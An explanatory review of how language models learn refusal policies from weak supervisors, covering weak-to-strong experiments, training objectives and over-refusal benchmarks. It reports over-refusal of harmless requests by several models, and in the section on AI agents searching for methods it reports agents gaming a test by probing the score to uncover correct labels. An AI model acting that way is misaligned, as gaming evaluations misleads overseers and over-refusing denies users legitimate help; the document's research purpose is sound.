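# From safety classification to written refusals under weak supervision

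## What is a refusal policy, and when is its supervision weak?

A refusal policy is a language model's pattern of declining, partly answering or fully answering requests. The developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to decline requests that could lead to serious harm, such as one for a protocol for obtaining a dangerous pathogen, and to answer the rest, which are far more common. This training needs a supervisor, a person or another model that indicates which answers are good. The supervisor is weak when it is less capable than the model it trains. Researchers who work on weak supervision study how good a model can become when its supervisor makes mistakes that the model would have avoided with better training.

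### Labels and policies

A safety classifier takes a prompt or a finished answer and returns one label from a fixed list, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Companies use classifiers as filters around their assistants. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in its September 2026 documentation for the model Fable 5.1 that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin for cybersecurity requests. The assistant behind the filter has no fixed list of labels, so it has to write a response.

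It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the request and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the request with its context, $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ is the text before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A refusal policy $\pi_\theta$ is the set of probabilities a model gives to all possible answers, from refusal to full help, for each request in its context. For the same request, a curt refusal, a refusal with a safer suggestion and a complete set of instructions all have some probability, though often a tiny one.

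Repeated sampling shows how much a model's responses to the same prompt can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, sampling each model twenty times per prompt with different random seeds and temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Some of this variation is noise from the judge, and some comes from mixing temperatures, since changing the temperature changes the distribution being sampled. But with the temperature held at 1.0, five samples per prompt still produced conflicting labels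 for roughly 13% to 24% of prompts. A single label per prompt therefore can't distinguish a request that a model always refuses from one that it refuses six times in ten.

The context in the definition matters too, because most deployed assistants run under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt across eight families for 13 models. It used two measures from signal detection theory: discriminability, which is how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the response criterion, which is the model's general reluctance to refuse. The family of system prompt accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the criterion and 8% in discriminability. All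 13 models refused more readily under instructions to refuse than under instructions to answer, though the three proprietary models saw only about 30 requests each, so the finding rests mainly on the ten open ones. A rise in refusals may therefore mean that a model tells requests apart better, or only that it refuses more readily.

### Over-refusal

When the threshold for refusing is low enough, a model starts to refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this exaggerated safety and tests for it with 250 safe prompts that use similar words to unsafe ones. For example, a safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and the matching unsafe prompt asks about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues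 concluded that the model was oversensitive to particular words.

A model is now usually said to over-refuse when it withholds a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one exists, the definition given in *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's examples include a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The concept is needed because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful prompts but be useless.

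Models that refuse more harmful requests have tended to refuse more safe ones too. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the share of toxic prompts a model rejected and the share of safe prompts it rejected. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.836, for a newer set of models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more.

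This looks like a tendency of current training rather than a law. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on biology questions and found that most answered more than 98% of the benign ones. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the risky questions but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones, and its false refusals clustered in topics close to dangerous ones. But when they retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks after its first run, its refusal rate on risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on benign questions changed by no more than about two percentage points.

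### The weak-to-strong experiment

The standard way to study weak supervision comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which uses models of different sizes.

1. The experimenter fine-tunes a small model, that is, trains it further, on correctly labelled examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels a held-out set of prompts that were absent from its own training. Its labels then contain the mistakes it makes on new material.
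3. A larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels and never sees the correct ones.
4. Another copy of the larger model trains on the correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

All three models then take the same test, and the result is the performance gap recovered (PGR). Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, write it as

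$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the test, the student on 78% and the ceiling model on 90%. The student has gained 8 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 1 means weak labels did as well as correct ones, 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means it is worse. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, PGR is sensitive to noise. If the ceiling were 72%, one point of noise in the student's score would move PGR by 0.5.

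A student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the errors, so it is not obvious that it should ever do better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large model has already learned most of what a task requires from its original training on text, so weak labels need only show it which task to do. Their results partly support this. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, typically recovered about half of the gap on language-understanding tasks. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

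Better methods have since raised that number in small experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

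Nearly all of this work is on classification. In the three test sets of Wen and colleagues, the model chooses between two labels, and in the safety task of Ye and colleagues, it sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. Burns and colleagues also included chess puzzles, where the model has to produce a move, but that move can be checked against the best one. They left out the reinforcement learning step that uses a preference predictor to train an assistant, and listed complicated generative tasks as future work.

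### Why the supervisor may be weak

Today the usual reason for weak supervision is cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 2.4 million answers, including some from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and had each one judged three times by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. In BioTIER, three small commercial models vote on whether much stronger ones have refused. Cui and colleagues used an even cheaper method, searching the answers to their 80,000 prompts for typical refusal phrases. These are evaluations, but cost also matters in training, where a judge may have to read every answer the student samples.

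The other reason supervision can be weak is that human reviewers may lack the ability to judge what they are reviewing. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of code too intricate for any human reviewer to reliably declare safe to run. In specialist fields, reviewers already lack the knowledge they need. Hired annotators did worse than a panel of language models at deciding which borderline prompts were harmless, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of domain knowledge. Marshall and colleagues needed 15 experts with doctorates and three rounds of review to settle 542 biology prompts.

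In most experiments a small model stands in for the overstretched human supervisor, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas today's large models have some trouble reproducing a small model's errors. Second, the large model's original training text already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, and that knowledge is easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down.

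### Four ways to shape a policy

A supervisor can give a classifier only labels, but it can supervise a policy by writing, selecting or scoring answers, or by ranking them in pairs.

If it writes them, the student learns by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means reproducing the given answers token by token. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\right]$$

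where $D$ is the collection of requests and written answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and the other symbols are as before. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to each token the supervisor wrote. Everything in the answer counts, from the decision to refuse down to the phrasing of the apology. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), direct copying of a weaker model ties the student to a less capable policy and erodes general abilities that it already had.

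A supervisor that only selects answers does not need to write well. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of prompts on the same topic, one asking for history or explanation and the other for something like propaganda. A model answers both, and a checker keeps only verified refusals for the harmful prompt and, in the later version of the data, only verified non-refusals for the benign one. The student can then be trained on the remaining answers with the same SFT loss. A weak checker introduces errors by keeping or discarding the wrong answers, but the student never trains on text the checker wrote.

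Scores carry more information than a yes or no. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), the rubric for harmlessness runs from -3 to 3 and gives a bare "I can't answer" exactly 0, below a reply that tries to steer the user away from harm. Reinforcement learning then pushes the student toward high-scoring answers. With nothing to hold it back, the student could drift toward whatever text the judge happens to overrate, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

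$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this setting $D$ supplies only the requests, and the student samples the answers $y$ itself. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally one already trained with SFT. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and is zero when they agree. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this movement more heavily.

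The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is that best policy and $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by $Z(x)$, a constant for each request, makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula shows what a scoring error costs. Say a judge overrates a harmful answer by one point relative to a refusal, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the harmful answer against the refusal then come out $e^2$, or about 7.4, times higher than an accurate judge would have made them. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the exponential explains why small, consistent misjudgements deserve attention.

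Often a supervisor can say which of two answers is better without being able to put a number on either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs. It assumes that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the best policy for $r(x,y)$, which turns each hidden score into a ratio of probabilities plus a term in $Z(x)$. Both answers belong to the same request, so that term cancels, and there is no need to train a separate scoring model. What remains is

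$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big]$$

with the shorthand

$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for how much the student has raised the log probability of an answer above its value in the starting model.

Each item in $D$ is now a request with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student widens the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the starting model. To teach refusal, a trainer pairs each harmful request with a refusal as $y_w$ and a compliant answer as $y_l$. As Razin and colleagues note, the rater who picks the preferred answer may be a person or an AI model, and a weak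 rater will sometimes pick the wrong one.

A wrong label in a classification experiment gives one bit of wrong information about one example, whereas a wrong judgement about a written answer can make a whole style of answering more likely, even on requests the supervisor never saw. This leaves two open questions about using a weak supervisor to train a refusal policy by one of these routes. How much of the gap to a well-supervised model does the student close, on both harmful and harmless requests? And which of the supervisor's mistakes appear in the student's answers?

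## What have weak labels taught strong safety classifiers?

In classification, strong students usually end up more accurate than the weak models that labeled their training data, though they copy some of those models' mistakes. How much of the gap between the weak models and a strong model trained on correct labels they close depends heavily on the task, and only a few studies have used a safety task.

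### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family (the students) on labels produced by smaller models from the same family (the supervisors). The students chose between two labels on 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Even with very weak supervisors, students recovered more than 20% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels, and larger students recovered more.

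In the chess puzzles, the student wrote a move. PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, which PGR can't show because it compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling.

The weakest results came from reward modeling, where the student scored existing answers and ranked them by score. The comparisons between answers came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. PGR almost never passed 0.2, even when the weak and strong models were close in size. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling did worse than the language datasets.

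A small experiment also addressed the worry that a large model's original training text already contained the answers. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labeled pictures for a newer vision model that had been trained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So, at least on images, students can outperform their supervisors without having been trained on labels beforehand.

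### Copied mistakes

When there are only two labels, a student that rejects a wrong label is automatically right. Let $a$ be the share of examples the supervisor labels correctly, $p$ the share of those correct labels that the student agrees with, and $q$ the share of the supervisor's wrong labels that the student copies. The student's accuracy is then

$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

and it beats the supervisor when $(1-a)(1-q) > a(1-p)$, that is, when it corrects more labels than it spoils. Take a supervisor that is right on 70 prompts out of 100. A student that rejects 12 of the 30 wrong labels and 4 of the 70 correct ones gets 78 right. It has still copied 18 mistakes.

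This copying shows up in how often the two models agree. A student that was always right would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70 prompts, but the student in the example agrees on 84. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in all their tasks, with agreement after plain fine-tuning often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did, which is surprising because a larger model should be able to fit any set of labels more easily.

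Too much training makes the student's copying of its weak supervisor worse. In reward modeling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR there and 15 on the language datasets. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which someone relying on a weak supervisor wouldn't have.

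The same thing happens on safety data. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CAI-Harmless, a dataset that pairs each request with two answers, one preferred over the other for harmlessness. The student ranked the two answers. One set of 4,000 examples trained the supervisors and ceiling models, another received weak labels, and a third was used for testing. The models came from two old and small families, GPT-2 and Pythia. More accurate supervisors produced more accurate students. But after enough passes over the weak labels, GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, fell below the 90.95% accuracy of GPT-2-Base, the small model that had supervised it.

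Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Write $E_{\text{student}}$ and $E_{\text{sup}}$ for the two models' errors against the truth, and $D$ for the disagreement between them, all measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences. Then

$$\left|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{sup}}\right| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

for some constant $C$. Training on weak labels works by shrinking $D$, so a student that fits them perfectly ends up exactly as good as its supervisor. The bound is too loose to predict numbers: if a model ever gives a label a probability as low as 1%, the paper's $C$ is already about 650. A second theorem is more hopeful. It assumes that the student could represent the truth exactly, that the functions it can learn form a convex set (as when only its last layer is retrained), and that training uses a reversed form of the divergence. Under those conditions the student's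 error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. Taken together, the theorems put the student's whole gain in its disagreement with the supervisor, which is the very thing that training on weak labels tries to remove.

The study also measured calibration. When a calibrated classifier assigns a label 80% probability, that label is correct about 80% of the time, which matters for any filter that blocks requests above a set probability. Larger models tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, so the supervisor that produces the most accurate student may not produce the best calibrated one.

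Any conclusions about safety from this dataset should be cautious. Pythia-70M picked the preferred answer 92.45% of the time after training on correct labels. A model with only 70 million parameters is unlikely to understand much about harm, so surface features are probably enough to identify the preferred answer in most pairs.

A student can also do worse than its supervisor for reasons other than overtraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained classifiers to find unwanted material in pretraining text, using a small model's labels to train a larger one. The larger model beat its supervisor when labeling individual tokens but was consistently worse when labeling whole documents.

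### Helping the student to disagree

If the gain lies in disagreement, one remedy is to encourage it. Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability for a label, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two predictions. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and, for the largest students, climbs to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student first follows the supervisor and gradually relies more on its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.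 It slightly worsened results for smaller students.

The rounding step depends on having few possible labels. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that half of each training batch fell on each side, which suits a dataset with two equally common labels. They note that this balancing is practical only for classification with few classes, and written answers don't split evenly into two groups.

For reward modeling, they found that a different method helped. Before the student saw any weak rankings, they fine-tuned it on the text of the requests and answers, both good and bad, without showing which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra step. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so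 the student could have learned from their quality. The result is still interesting for refusals because learning to reproduce answers made the student a better judge of them, though nobody tested what this student would write.

A student model may also learn more from weak labels than its predictions show. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a model's internal activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on a model that had not been fine-tuned and 78% on one fine-tuned with weak labels. That 78% was clearly better than the fine-tuned model's own predictions and not far below the 82% from full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right distinction easier to find in the activations, even where the model's output still followed the supervisor's mistakes.

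### Sorting prompts into safe and unsafe

Ye and colleagues applied the method directly to safety, with a student that labeled prompts. They took 6,421 unsafe prompts from two existing test sets, AdvBench and S-Eval, and had ChatGPT write safe ones, for a total of 5,047. The supervisor was GPT-2 small and the student GPT-2 medium, both from 2019. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, so

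$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.750 - 0.725}{0.863 - 0.725} = 0.181$$

They then tried to improve the labels by training several supervisors on random resamples of the data and letting them vote. The student's score rose to 0.754, but PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor had also improved, from 0.725 to 0.731, while the ceiling stayed the same. A trainer who chose methods by PGR alone would reject the vote, even though it produced the higher-scoring classifier. The changes are small and the paper gives no error margins, so the vote may have had no effect.

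The safe prompts were also very easy, covering topics like the cultural significance of music festivals and the beliefs of Hinduism and Jainism. None of the examples in the paper resembles an attack, as a question about killing a Python process does. The score is therefore weak evidence about over-refusal.

In one example from the paper, the models were asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos. The ceiling model apologized and declined, the supervisor wrote about being grateful to its parents, and the student wrote that it had nobody to thank. This is a single example from very weak models, but the student's answer suggests it had not learned to refuse, even though it had closed part of the gap on labels.

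Ye and colleagues also included a task in which the student wrote text. GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued sentences taken from the web, and the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated each continuation from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model, where lower is better. The paper prints a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives

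$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} = 0.627$$

The printed figure is the share of the gap that remained. Once that is corrected, the result looks much better than the one for labels, though the two scales are hardly comparable. An answer can also get a low toxicity score without making sense. One of the student's continuations rambles about being a black knight and a New York City, and it counts as non-toxic under the paper's threshold of 0.5.

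### Ranking answers from a different dataset

All these tests resemble the data the student trained on, but a deployed model meets many other kinds of requests and answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained weakly supervised reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. The students ranked answers they were given. The harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, which differ in their prompts, the style of their answers and how annotators judged those answers. The accuracies below, in percent, are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The last column gives the accuracy of the same student model trained on correct labels from the same training dataset.

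| Trained on | Tested on | Supervisor | Student | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 61.6 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 77.0 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
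| RAIL | RAIL | 89.2 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 68.6 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.6 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

The student matched or beat its supervisor in every row and scored at most about two points below the model trained on correct labels. The choice of training data mattered more. On RAIL, a student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 11 points below one trained on RAIL itself, and correct PKU-SafeRLHF labels would have recovered only two of those points. The effect of training on a different dataset depends on the pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, students trained on Anthropic Harmless or RAIL did better than the student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

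Averaged over two model families and over safety and helpfulness datasets, the student was 1.01 points below its ceiling on its own dataset. On other datasets, it was 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels from the dataset under test. Training on correct labels from the original dataset still left a gap of 5.22 points, so better weak labels would not reduce that part. The weak labels accounted for the remaining 1.15 points, which Le and colleagues reduced to 0.23 with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training.

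These students closed far more of the gap on their own datasets than the reward models of 2023 did. One likely reason is that supervisor and student were much closer in ability. The Llama students had also already been trained as assistants, so they could probably already recognize harmless answers to some extent. The confidence term helped less here than on the language datasets. It widened the average gap to 1.56 points on the students' own datasets and made the Llama student perform worse than its supervisor on RAIL.

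The results for Qwen, the second model family, are a real example of how a small gap between supervisor and ceiling distorts PGR. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 88.79%. The student's PGR is therefore more than 10, although it beat the supervisor by less than one point.

The datasets also link harmlessness to answer length, which matters for refusals. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs, but in only 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore be right on up to two thirds of the pairs in RAIL. A student could learn that short answers are safe, and so favor curt refusals. Le and colleagues don't show that their models did this. They also didn't train any model to write answers from these scores. The closest they came was using the reward models to select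 the best of four answers in a test of helpfulness.

### Letting AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an improvement from 0.23 to 0.97 on chat preferences, by far the largest in this line of work. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents produced it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ranked given chat answers or judged whether given solutions to math and coding problems were correct. None of the three tasks concerned safety.

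The methods transferred unevenly to math and code. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The runner-up reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the runner-up relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, which was much less on code.

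Another reason for caution is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their PGR each time, which let them tune against the test set. Some kept the models with the luckiest random seeds. Others uncovered correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught exploiting the set-up. But even an honest search of this kind uses correct labels to decide which methods to keep, so a developer with only a weak supervisor can't run it.

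According to the technical report, the production-scale trial used a method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiments, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the most effective one. The method first has the untrained student pick the better of two answers, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, combines the student's and supervisor's judgments into a corrected label, and trains the student on the result. This cycle runs twice. On Claude Sonnet 4, the first step failed because the base model's preferences between answers were too faint to correct any labels. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was their question format, which allowed only a one-token choice between A and B. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) later gave such agents ten alignment problems, again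 ones that benchmarks or automated audits can score.

### Findings to test on written refusals

- Students usually beat their supervisors at labeling and ranking. With two labels, rejecting a wrong one is enough, but a student that departs from a bad refusal may write another bad answer.
- Larger students copy fewer mistakes, and long training brings the mistakes back. In a written refusal there is also wording and tone to copy.
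- Practice on the text of answers makes a student better at ranking them. It might also lead the student to write like the worst of them.
- Rewarding confidence helped greatly on two-label tasks and unreliably on preferences. For a policy, more confidence could simply mean refusing more firmly in the wrong places.
- Changing the dataset can cost more accuracy than weak labels do. A student that refuses well on one collection of harmful requests may fail on another, even with a perfect supervisor.

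## What changes when the student writes an answer?

A student that labels prompts can err only by labeling a harmful prompt safe or a safe prompt harmful. A student that writes answers can also refuse to help a worried user and lecture them instead, or apologize and then give dangerous instructions. To count such answers or train on them, researchers usually turn them back into labels, so they see only the mistakes that their labels distinguish.

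### Five answers to one request

Suppose someone asks an assistant how thieves steal keyless-entry cars. Either the owner of such a car or a thief might ask this. The table sketches five possible answers and the two kinds of label they would probably receive.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant writes | Safe or unsafe | Refused or complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | "I can't help with that." | Safe | Refused |
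| Hedged refusal | Car theft worries many people, and the local police may have advice. | Safe | Usually refused |
| Safe completion | Thieves can extend the signal of a key inside the house. A signal-blocking pouch or a steering lock makes this harder. | Safe | Depends on the rule |
| Disclaimed compliance | An apology and a reminder that theft is a crime, then a list of equipment and the steps for using it | Unsafe | Complied, unless the apology counts as a refusal |
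| Full compliance | The same list and steps without the apology | Unsafe | Complied |

A safe/unsafe label treats the hard refusal, the hedged refusal and the safe completion as the same, although only the safe completion helps the owner. A weak supervisor that gives only this label therefore doesn't train the student to favor the safe completion. A refused/complied label doesn't record harm, so it has to group the safe completion with either the hard refusal or the harmful instructions for a burglar.

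Researchers disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic but omits the actionable details. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, counts partial compliance as compliance, but it counts general principles only if they are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. XSTest has a third label, partial refusal, between full refusal and full compliance, so Röttger and colleagues could report Llama 2's partial refusals of safe prompts separately from its full refusals. Because the rules differ, refusal rates are hard to compare across studies.

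The papers treat disclaimed compliance more consistently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, *SomaliBench Eval* and *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) all count a warning followed by real instructions as compliance. The last also uses separate labels for harmful answers that do and don't acknowledge the harm.

### Action, rationale and wording

A more detailed scheme comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They drew on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations, and described each answer in three layers:

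- **Action:** whether the answer delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for.
- **Rationale:** the reason the model gives for not complying, which may be a lack of ability, its developer's rules, ethics or nothing at all.
- **Wording:** whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and which of eleven features accompany it, such as an apology, criticism of the request or an offer of other help.

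An annotator codes the action by reading the whole answer and checking only whether it delivers the specific thing the user requested. Li and colleagues chose this rule because models often announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse. Searching for refusal phrases can therefore misclassify replies, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that such a search had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals in words that the search didn't cover. One small model caused the opposite error by opening compliant answers with "As an AI".

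The action layer measures whether the model did the task but doesn't capture whether the answer was harmful. Li and colleagues code rationale and wording only for answers that did not comply, so when a model complies but adds a warning, their data don't record the warning. Anyone using the scheme to supervise a refusal policy would need a separate label for harm.

Sixteen models were tested on 200 prompts, 132 from SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests, and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.5 labeled the answers, after its action label matched the human one in 95 of 100 trial cases. The models complied fully 17% of the time, complied partially 4% of the time, and declined 77% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the provider's filter blocked the request before the model could reply. Full and partial compliance together ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B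 with reasoning on. Models declined 95% of prompts about violent crimes but only 47% of those asking for specialized advice, such as medical or legal, where a full answer may be harmless.

Responses between full compliance and outright refusal are more common than the 4% of answers that partly complied would suggest. In 39% of the answers that declined, the model also gave some other substantive help, such as steps for securing one's own account instead of steps for breaking into someone else's. That is nearly a thousand answers, compared with 120 that partly complied. A safe completion can count as partial compliance or as a refusal with other help, depending on whether the safe part belongs to what the user asked for.

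Two models with similar refusal rates can also write very different refusals. GPT-4o declined 157 of the 200 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 159. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and apologized in 94%. Sonnet 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 89% and almost never apologized. It also provided other help in 35% of its refusals, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. A student that learned to reproduce these answers would therefore refuse differently depending on which model supervised it, even though the two models would be nearly interchangeable as sources of refused/complied labels.

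### Recognizing harm is not enough

A model's written reason for refusing is weak evidence that it recognized the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, therefore has its judge assess separately whether a response withheld help and whether it showed any awareness of the danger. A damaged model can look safe by giving "blind" refusals, which withhold help without showing any such awareness. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), for example, after researchers removed some of the models' internal connections, some models refused almost every request involving harmful content, even when asked only to detect or explain the harm.

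A model can also represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each token. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the fixed formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. The model has processed the whole request by both points.

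When the model mistakenly answered harmful prompts, their activations at the end of the instruction were close to those of harmful prompts it refused. Just before the reply, they were close to those of harmless prompts it answered. When the model mistakenly refused harmless prompts, their activations were close to those of harmless prompts it answered at the end of the instruction, and close to those of harmful prompts it refused just before the reply. Activations at the earlier position seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the later position whether the model is about to refuse.

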